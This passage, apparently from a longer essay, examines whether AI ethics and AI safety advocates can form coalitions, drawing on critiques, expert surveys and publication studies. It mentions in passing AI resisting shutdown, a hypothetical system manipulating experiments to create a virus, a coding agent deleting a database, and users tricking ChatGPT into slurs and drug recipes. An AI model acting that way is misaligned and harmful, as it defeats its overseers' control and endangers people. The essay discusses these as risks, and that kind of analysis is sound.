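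Häggström reports a related argument by Torres that safety advocates who now want to slow AI down will join the accelerationists, who want to develop it as fast as possible, once they believe alignment is solved. Some evidence supports this. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement on AI risk and then raced ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt, but a footnote to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. An ally who rejects superintelligence in principle should therefore expect the alliance with MIRI to end eventually. That is no reason to refuse a joint campaign for a halt now, because both would want one until somebody showed how to build such systems safely.

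An idea's origins are weaker evidence about the people who hold it today. Häggström calls much of the paper "grievance archaeology" and points out that Gebru and Torres shortened a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had ranked replacement by digital intelligence as a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In the words they cut, he acknowledged that these problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", from which readers in AI ethics would have learned that he was a possible ally.

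Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, describes how present harms can be neglected even when everyone includes them in the agenda. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) starts from a speech in which the US vice president, Kamala Harris, defined AI safety as "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to vulnerable groups. President Biden's executive order of the same autumn combined measures on housing, work and education with technical protocols for the most advanced models. AI ethics could count this as a success if the only danger were that catastrophic risk would displace present harms, but Chen fears that the heading "safety" narrows what anyone can demand under it.

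Chen draws a comparison with police reform in the 1940s from *The First Civil Right* by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this legitimised lawful violence. Reformers turned to whether police and prisons followed fair procedures, and stopped asking how much violence the state should use. The modernised system then grew. Activists who object to the extraction of data and the decline of workers' power may likewise only be able to enforce technical audits, evaluations and risk mitigation.

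Splitting a coalition's effort equally would not prevent this narrowing. However, one historical parallel cannot show that the narrowing is happening in AI, and Chen claims only that it could. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether groups that once demanded bans on surveillance began asking for audits after they joined a safety coalition. The argument also applies to some people on Chen's own side. Gebru and colleagues demand disclosure of training data, which is a reporting requirement that a company could meet without changing its business.

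Some of these critics have since criticised the newer coalitions. In spring 2026 Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. One speaker was Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who welcomed a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) reviewed the recording with Maréchal, a policy researcher. Alex Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing, and accused another speaker of shifting accountability away from the officials and companies who connect AI to critical systems. Maréchal blamed the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy". She argued that progressives, who dislike the technology industry, mistake effective altruists for friends because effective altruists are fighting the industry's right wing.

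Maréchal's own account complicates the charge of displacement. A few weeks earlier, Maréchal had attended a press conference Sanders held with union leaders, including nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. Apart from a few remarks about superintelligence, Maréchal thought Sanders was right about labour. Sanders seems to have added a subject without dropping labour. Maréchal also raises an objection that rebalancing the agenda would not answer. *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (Maréchal, 2026) criticises professionals who judge policy proposals apart from their political context. On that view, Bannon's politics count against a joint proposal however good its text is.

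### Complaints from AI safety

Critics in AI safety worry that allies will make them say less than they believe. MIRI's communications manager wrote in its 2024 strategy that laws meant to keep humanity alive would probably "be ground down into ineffective compromises" by ordinary political bargaining. The manager added that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with MIRI in private but give a "watered-down version of the message" in public.

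In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), the organization's president, Nate Soares, argues for bluntness because listeners are good at picking up social cues. He says advocates who seem ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone invite others to treat the belief as shameful. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a staff member accepts that MIRI will sometimes lose respectability by speaking bluntly.

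This position depends on how much partial success is worth. A law that halves the number of people wrongly refused loans does roughly half the good of a law that ends the practice. If MIRI is right that only a worldwide halt will prevent extinction, a partial halt may do no good. MIRI would then lose far more by compromising than a campaigner against biased lending would. Safety advocates who think that better testing or incident reports gradually lower the odds of catastrophe risk much less by compromising.

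Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, offers evidence that frankness about extinction can work. Some people had advised the campaign group ControlAI to focus on "current issues" instead. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence. This shows that politicians will publicly support such a campaign, but not what they would give up for it or whether a joint campaign would have won over more of them.

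Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more concerned that allies would change what the movement asks for. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he expects organisers to recruit people through worries about job losses and the environment and through anger at technology companies, because complicated arguments about loss of control do not draw crowds. Those causes are more politically attractive and could take over the movement.

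Leicht gives two reasons why the original agenda would struggle to hold its place. First, useful demands change as the technology does. A movement that had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Second, no one can see the risk of extinction fall. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and measure their progress by the number of deaths, but AI safety has no such count. Some apparent victories could do harm, for example if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models and used them only internally.

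The movement might then win remedies that do nothing about catastrophic risk. A politician could answer a general demand to regulate AI with a moratorium on new data centres or a child-safety law. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) mentions both demands when describing Leicht's worry about an "omnicause".

This forecast is about one kind of alliance, a broad popular movement in the name of AI safety. Leicht does not object to narrow groups that speak for their own constituencies, and praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Such groups could support one another on individual bills, an approach close to the incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas recommend.

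Alliances can also tie AI safety to one political party. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to see the asteroid as one more political cause. The essay argues that safety advocates should engage in politics that the mission requires, such as treaties and controls on computing power, but keep their other opinions to themselves.

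The essay uses climate change as a warning and gives three reasons the issue became associated with the left. Fossil-fuel companies spent decades portraying it as left-wing, the remedies already resembled what the left wanted, and activists took up other causes, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a left-wing package. The first two reasons don't depend on the activists' other causes, so staying silent on those might not have prevented the association. One reader replied that avoiding the left had been the worse mistake for AI safety, because safety-minded people who shared the left's wariness of commercial motives would not have joined the AI companies. The essay recommends cultivating champions in both parties, and the coalition that includes Sanders and Bannon is an attempt to do that.

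Engineers can also make the scoping argument that Roytburg and Miller report. A test for whether a language model explains how to make a nerve agent is much easier to write than a test for whether the model is "just". But some demands from AI ethics are specific. Engineers can document training data, as Gebru and colleagues ask, and restrict themselves to "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols", as Gebru and Torres urge. Some aims of AI safety, such as ensuring that humanity is not "fully disempowered", are at least as hard to test.

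### Replies from defenders of alliance

In the literature up to mid-2024, Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, despite expecting the two communities to accuse each other equally of stealing attention. Safety researchers objected to demands that they stop talking about extinction, but hardly ever to work on bias or privacy. Häggström, whose own research is mostly in AI safety, concluded that the quarrel was mainly over attention and resources, since both fields want AI to benefit society. Leicht and MIRI have since made the complaints more even, but they direct theirs at fellow safety advocates and do not ask anyone in AI ethics to be quiet.

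If Häggström is right, evidence that attention spills over from one field to the other could settle much of the dispute. It would not satisfy Chen, who objects to what policymakers do with the attention, or Gebru and Torres, who distrust the people receiving it. Häggström adds that much depends on whether existential risk is real. If it is a ghost story, as Meredith Whittaker says, money spent on it is wasted even when AI ethics loses nothing. If it is real, some loss to AI ethics might be justified.

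Häggström also proposes, as a concession, that safety advocates emphasize longtermism less in public, because if the warnings are correct, people alive today and those they love are in danger within years. That would remove one of the targets of the 2023 reply while weakening the case for safety work only slightly.

A more ambitious reply is that both kinds of harm come from the same causes and people, and have the same remedies. A few companies decide what to build, they rush to keep up with competitors, and outsiders have little power to stop them. Whether their products turn out to be unreliable text generators that officials trust too much or forerunners of superintelligence, the public bears a risk it did not choose. Slower development, outside scrutiny and legal liability would reduce that risk in either case. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, interviewed by Transformer,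 regards worries about jobs, surveillance and data centres as "symptoms" of "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives".

Häggström also quotes a technical argument for cooperation from the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander wrote two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, when users had already tricked it into producing racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine. He urged people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by it to take the same side, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

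Each version of the argument from shared causes addresses only some harms. Better control of models would help against slurs and drug recipes, but not against an employer who uses AI to monitor workers. That system already does what its owner wants, and better control would only make it more useful. Making companies answerable to the public is not enough either, because a publicly owned laboratory with excellent oversight could still lose control of a system that nobody knew how to align. The argument therefore supports joint action against secrecy, haste and immunity from liability, but it helps much less with harms that would persist even if models were obedient or companies were accountable.

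Defenders of alliance also answer the complaint about dilution by pointing out that warnings about catastrophic risk alone have done little to mobilise the public. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, which Transformer cites, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, but that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

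*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking more about existential risk. It also contrasts the small turnout at safety protests with town meetings on data centres that had to move outdoors to fit everyone. Transformer estimated that a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. John Sherman, a campaigner whose main concern is extinction, told Transformer that advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

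These figures are less independent than they look, because the Seismic Foundation ran the surveys and both lead authors on the paper about messages work there. Concern fell while campaigning increased, but that does not show that the campaigning caused the fall. A bigger problem for Sherman is that the same evidence supports Leicht. If people care far more about data centres than about extinction, a movement that recruits them through data centres may never get beyond that side issue.

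### What pooling would do to each cause

Arithmetic can settle part of the dispute. In an invented example, an ethics group and a safety group each have 10 units of effort, such as staff time or money. Working separately, each gives 8 units to its own cause and 2 to the other's, so each cause receives 10. If they pool their 20 units and split them equally, each cause still receives 10.

Members of both groups may still feel that they have lost, because only 5 of their own group's 10 units now go to its cause, down from 8. The partner makes up the other 3, but someone who watches only their own organisation will not see them. To support either complaint, a critic has to count what the cause receives from everyone.

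An unequal split leaves one cause with less than the 10 units it had before. If the partners divide the pool 70/30, one cause receives 14 units and the other 6. A cause that gets a share *p* of a total *T* gains from the alliance only if *pT* is greater than 10. With a 30% share, the total would have to exceed 33.3 units, so the alliance would need to attract over two-thirds more effort than the groups had separately.

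Measures that serve both causes change the result. Suppose *j* of the 20 units go to measures such as outside inspections that check models for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and each of these units counts fully toward both causes. If the partners split the rest equally, each cause receives *j* + (20 − *j*)/2, or 10 + *j*/2. Even a cause that gets only 30% of the rest comes out ahead once *j* reaches 6. Disputes over strategy and wording reduce what each cause receives, because effort spent on them serves neither.

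| Arrangement | Units for present harms | Units for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Groups work separately | 10 | 10 |
| Pool of 20, equal split | 10 | 10 |
| Pool of 20, 70% to catastrophic risk | 6 | 14 |
| Pool grows to 40, 70% to catastrophic risk | 12 | 28 |
| Pool of 20, 4 units on measures that serve both, rest split equally | 12 | 12 |
| Pool of 20, 4 units lost to coordination, rest split equally | 8 | 8 |

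Both complaints are correct in the last row, and neither is correct in the fourth. A critic who looked only at shares would misjudge the fourth row, because present harms receive a much smaller share there than before.

The table is based on the assumption that every unit is equally useful, which some critics deny. For Chen, 10 units of audits might help workers less than 6 units of organising against surveillance. On MIRI's view, effort against catastrophic risk may achieve nothing until it reaches some threshold. If the threshold were 14 units, neither an equal split of 20 units nor the earlier separate campaigns would be of any use to MIRI.

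The complaints also depend on whether a joint agenda increases total resources and on who decides how to divide them. Gebru and colleagues are thinking of agendas set by funders, famous scientists and technology executives, who might well prioritise catastrophic risk. Leicht is thinking of a movement whose members set the agenda by turning up, and they would mostly turn up over jobs and data centres. Each could be right about a different coalition. In many alliances, nobody controls a common pool of resources. Groups that sign a statement together but keep their own budgets, for example, have not yet had to divide anything. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, people protesting against a local data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence.

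## What expert rankings show about agreement

Partners in a joint campaign could divide their effort more easily if experts already agreed on which AI risks are worst. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this in a Delphi study, a survey with several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. The five risks with the highest severity scores include dangerous AI abilities, which concern AI safety researchers, and concentration of power and false information, which concern AI ethics researchers. This suggests convergence, but a critic who calls such agreement superficial could question what the scores measure and who gave them.

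### How the experts rated 24 risks

Panel members needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some were invited, some came through colleagues, and others nominated themselves. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, the researchers showed the panel charts of everyone's ratings and their written reasons, with names removed.

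The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted into seven groups: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious use; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the failures and limitations of AI systems. It includes the main concerns of both communities, from unfair discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes.

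Each expert rated the severity of only those of the 24 risks they said they knew well. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The experts did this for a "business as usual" future and for one with "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. A risk's mean severity is the average of the levels, numbered 1 to 5, weighted by the probabilities the experts gave them.

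The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted these ratings as a consensus if at least 90% fell within one point of the median (the middle answer) and a majority fell exactly on it. The majority required is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity because they thought one unsuitable for answers spread over several levels, so the study cannot show that experts reached a consensus on which risks are worst.

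These five scored highest under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Estimated chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

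Only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth, so the order means very little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Five risks, which include concerns from both communities, stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

### Equal scores for different harms

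Two risks can have the same mean severity and be very different things to worry about. In this invented example, experts think risk A will almost certainly do moderate harm, while risk B might come to little or might be a disaster:

| Level of harm | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Minor | 10% | 20% |
| 3. Substantial | 45% | 25% |
| 4. Severe | 35% | 25% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 10% | 25% |
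| Mean severity | 3.45 | 3.45 |

Someone who wants to prevent mass death will fund B first, while someone who wants to spare people from harm that can be confidently expected may choose A. They can't learn from the mean that they disagree.

False information and dangerous capabilities have almost equal mean severities, but the estimated chance of catastrophe is 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. This gap is uncertain because the intervals overlap slightly and partly different groups of experts rated the two risks.

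The meaning of "catastrophic" is a bigger problem. Saeri and colleagues wanted one scale to cover ten areas of harm, so they gave "catastrophic", the top level, a separate threshold in each. It could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, a global collapse of democracy, or a total surveillance state. An expert who put 20% on catastrophe might have had any of these in mind.

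The panel's written comments show how widely the experts' interpretations differed. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in an otherwise flourishing society. Another thought AI-assisted financial scams had already passed the threshold, which this expert put at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. A third, writing about AI that pursues its own goals, imagined a system that manipulates laboratory experiments and creates a virus that kills humanity. This expert also counted a coding agent that deletes a company's database as a small instance of the same risk.

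Some of the probability in the headline result therefore belongs to economic losses on the scale of a bad year for a national economy, so the result does not show 18 separate routes to mass death, each with odds of one in ten or worse. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn against combining the 18 estimates into a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, since the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a joint estimate.

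The second scenario is vaguer still, because the researchers deliberately did not specify the pragmatic mitigations. They feared that details would anchor people's answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. When experts assumed mitigations, expected severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks. The panel therefore agreed that mitigations would help without having to agree on which ones, since one member might have had stricter testing in mind and another a tax on data centres.

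None of this proves that experts who gave the same score actually disagreed. Finding out would require comparing the harms they had in mind.

### Who agreed with whom

The severity ranking combines the judgements of overlapping but different groups. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 71 in false information. If half of a panel thought only the first subject was grave, the other half thought only the second was, and each rated only its own, both subjects would rank near the top. The table would then look like a compromise even though neither half had conceded anything. The real panel was surely less divided than that, but the severity table alone doesn't rule it out. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about the areas they work in.

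Another question avoids this problem because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. No risk was a top concern for much more than a quarter of the panel.

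The low maximum is partly due to the number of options. Someone picking three risks at random would include any given one 12.5% of the time, and the most popular risk was chosen about twice that often. If every expert used all three choices, the five most popular risks received about 39% of them, compared with 21% under random selection. The experts favoured some risks but did not agree on a shortlist. The taxonomy may also make them look more divided than they are, because a person worried about lies online had to choose between false information, deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth on severity, so the same panel's priorities could differ considerably depending on the question.

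An average can also hide disagreement among the experts who rated a risk. The average 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities could mean that every expert said roughly 20%, or that a quarter said 80% and the rest said 2%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about severity at the extremes, where they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The risks with more disagreement included dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which are two of the five most severe risks, as well as misalignment and the welfare of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the lack of past rates on which to base a forecast.

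The supplement describes the panel by region, type of employer, gender and self-declared expertise, but gives no results by discipline. This is a serious gap if the study is cited as evidence of convergence, because readers cannot tell whether researchers in AI ethics and AI safety gave similar ratings, whether one community dominated the average, or how many people from each took part. The expertise figures are a poor substitute for a breakdown by community. One hundred experts claimed knowledge of unfair discrimination and 125 of AI that pursues its own goals, but many may have claimed both, since the average panel member claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. That breadth suggests that much of the panel did not fit neatly into either community.

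The paper does not report how much ratings changed between rounds, so it cannot show whether the experts' ratings converged as they read one another's reasons. A natural next step is to compare the final ratings of discrimination specialists with those of loss-of-control specialists, on risks that both groups rated.

The sample was also skewed by region. Of those who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe, and only two people came from Africa. More importantly, the panel consisted of people who study or manage AI risk, some of whom volunteered. People who think most talk of AI risk is exaggerated had less reason to take part, so the study is better evidence of priorities among people worried about AI risk than of agreement among experts in general.

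Because the ratings were anonymous, experts had little to gain by slanting their answers. Many participants became co-authors of the paper, but this rewarded them for taking part, not for giving any particular rating. The charge that experts agree for strategic reasons is therefore much weaker against this study than against a signed open letter.

### What the rounds clarified

Defenders of cross-community work can reasonably argue from its method. People often appear to disagree because they have read a question differently, and repeated rounds give them a chance to notice, as several members of this panel did. One expert raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to risks from interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" after other members' comments. Another decided that the organisations that deploy AI were primarily responsible for misinformation polluting public debate, because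 they saw from the comments that the harm appears at deployment.

Other members read the same kind of feedback and kept their ratings. An expert on fraud rated governments and regulators "minimally responsible", arguing that judges are not responsible for crimes and that a regulator's job is to make someone else deal with the risk. A colleague who rated governments highly responsible might have agreed with this reasoning, because the study's definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. The fraud expert's comment reveals this ambiguity, which the score alone would not have shown.

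Experts interpreted questions about the welfare of AI systems in two different ways, and the rounds did not resolve the confusion. Some assessed harm to machines that might be sentient, while others assessed harm to people who wrongly believe that machines are sentient. Saeri and colleagues therefore left these results out of their main figures.

The panel agreed more clearly about who should act than about how severe the harms might be. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, and these ratings met the consensus rule for most risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility for most risks. The public, consumers and employees affected by AI decisions scored only 2 or 3, although the experts considered them, along with AI users, the most vulnerable.

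This matters to a coalition because its members can make joint demands of the same companies and ministries without agreeing on the odds of extinction. It also fits poorly with the fear that concern about catastrophic risk lets companies avoid responsibility, since a panel that ranked dangerous capabilities as most severe still held the developers responsible.

The consensus rule, which requires a majority of experts to choose the median and 90% to answer within a point of it, slightly favors agreement at the top of the scale. Among the vulnerability ratings, 81% of those with a median of 5 met the rule, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. A median of 5, the highest possible rating, means that about half the experts or more chose 5, so the majority requirement is nearly met already. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that about half chose 3. However, the 90% requirement is harder to meet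 at the top, because only two answers (4 and 5) are within a point of the median, compared with three for a median of 3.

The responsibility ratings also do not show whether experts agree about what the responsible parties should do, because the experts did not rate particular mitigations. An expert who wants regulators to break up the largest developers and one who wants regulators to license them could both have given regulators a 5. Saeri and colleagues add that disagreement about responsibility is largely normative, since it depends on where people think liability ought to lie, so more data would not settle it.

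### Disagreements that survived long discussion

If misunderstanding were the main cause of disagreement about AI risk, settling the definitions and giving people plenty of time to talk should lead them to agree. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they differ. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists referred by staff of the funder Open Philanthropy and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

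The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The precise definition required either human extinction or at least a million years in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

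The sceptics' median estimate rose only slightly, from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Events outside the project contributed to this small narrowing. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that politicians and the public began giving AI after the release of GPT-4.

The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as ARC Evals, now called METR, would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would be expected to close the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%. The groups disagreed mostly about longer-term questions: when AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop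 dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

This kind of stubbornness is common outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether researchers who had taken part in such projects said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

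Track records have not yet settled the matter. The institute had earlier run a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its near-term questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. The participants most worried about AI expected other people's long-range estimates of the danger to be higher than they were, so campaigners should be cautious about claiming that everyone who knows the subject shares their fears.

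In the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The groups were much closer on this question, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. A campaigner could truthfully say that both sides see a serious chance of AI doing terrible harm, without revealing that their estimates of existential catastrophe this century differed by a factor of more than 150. Because the question changed both the range of harms and the time allowed, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the wider range of harms alone.

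But the factor of 150 may matter less than it seems. One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, since both were far too high. Anyone who thinks this way can support the same precautions as someone who thinks the risk is much higher, and their agreement is substantive.

### Where the arguments diverge

The collaboration set sceptics against believers, and few of the sceptics were specialists of any kind, let alone researchers in AI ethics. *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, covers a larger and more varied group. Its three authors used language models to break down the arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two models extracted each argument independently, and another merged the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted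 arguments and had no reservations about 196.

The models classified each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, or a value judgement. They then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments to find root disagreements, the ones that would remain if all the others were resolved. On existential risk, about 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts, 11% values, and about 4% definitions. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether society could recover from a failure.

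Forecasts accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs, a similar pattern to the one above, but arguments about AI and human relationships were different. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion chatbot Replika, holds that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman values human contact more and doubts that comfort from a machine can replace it, though he does not dispute the measurements. Value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements on this topic. Both value judgements and definitions came up more often than their share of the premises would predict, but the sample was too small for either difference to be statistically significant.

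Optimists and pessimists about relationships often did not contradict each other. Only 26% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on this subject were incompatible, compared with 82% for existential risk. Disagreement can apparently be as superficial as agreement. A coalition that includes bereaved parents and religious leaders is therefore more likely to have purely verbal disputes about relationships than about extinction.

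These findings weaken the claim that everyone in the debate over existential risk means something different by the term. They don't refute it, because the models compared people who reached opposite conclusions, not people who appeared to agree. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some conflicts over meaning. The guests also weren't a balanced sample of AI safety and AI ethics, since one podcast host chose them.

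Bristow and colleagues, who do compare the two communities, partly agree with this account. They consider disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI one of the root differences, and trace disputes over urgency and funding to it. But they also find a difference in values that would remain if everyone accepted the same probabilities. AI safety research tends to aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two experts could therefore agree on what "catastrophic" means, give a risk the same score in a Delphi study, and still want to spend money on protecting different people.

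## What publications show about collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics

Experts who give a risk the same score may never work on it together. Publications help to check this because they show whose arguments researchers discuss, and whom they write with, when nobody is surveying them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how AI safety and AI ethics researchers treat each other's community in 3,550 papers, and Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers. Both studies found little contact between the two communities. It is harder to say whether this makes the public agreement superficial, partly because both datasets end in 2025, before the 2026 coalition formed.

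### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 1,770 AI ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences. AI safety has no such conference, so they combined an earlier dataset with publications from 35 laboratories and institutes and from some individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers. A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales.

The engagement scale measures how directly the authors address the other field's positions and priorities, whether to attack them or to build on them. A passing citation scores 2, and a paper scores 3 only if this discussion is a major thread. Borrowing the other field's techniques does not count. The integration scale measures how far the authors bring the concerns of both fields into one framework. A brief acknowledgement of the other field's concerns scores 2, an explicit argument that the two sets of concerns are connected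 scores 3, and a joint method or proposal scores 4. Scores below 3 count as low, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of AI ethics papers | Share of AI safety papers | Total papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,368 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
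| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. The differences between the fields in the three rarer modes were statistically significant. AI ethics papers were over four times as likely as AI safety papers to confront the other field, for instance by arguing, like Gebru and Torres, that a focus on future existential threats obscures present harms. This fits Häggström's impression that AI ethics researchers tell AI safety researchers to step back, but only 26 ethics papers were confrontational.

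Coexistence and bridging are more common in AI safety papers than in AI ethics papers, mostly because safety papers mention the other field more often. About 40% of safety papers refer to AI ethics or its literature, while 25% of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Among papers that refer to the other field, bridging is about equally common in safety (5.4%) and ethics (4.8%), and the difference in coexistence is not significant.

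In compartmentalised coexistence, groups appear united because they avoid the hard questions. This mode best fits the charge of superficial agreement. In one of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples, the groups divide the work ("you handle fairness, we handle alignment") without asking how the parts interact, so problems that belong to both can go unnoticed. Silva and Oduro point to studies that found toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. These are safety measures, but the researchers who documented the harm framed and published it as ethics, so a safety team that leaves fairness to others might never hear of it.

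Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores do not quite match their description of coexistence. They define it as lacking "substantive integration", but a paper needs a high integration score to be placed in this category. Papers in the category argue that the two fields' concerns are connected but do not discuss the other field's positions. A paper about fairness with one paragraph on safety risks, the kind of token gesture that critics complain about, scores only 2 on integration and is normally classed as disengaged.

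The number of coexisting papers, 72, therefore doesn't measure how many agreements are superficial. Token gestures are more likely to appear in the disengaged papers that mention the other field, which make up 21% of all the ethics papers and 34% of all the safety papers. But this group also includes papers that simply cite a useful result.

### Naming discrimination without working on fairness

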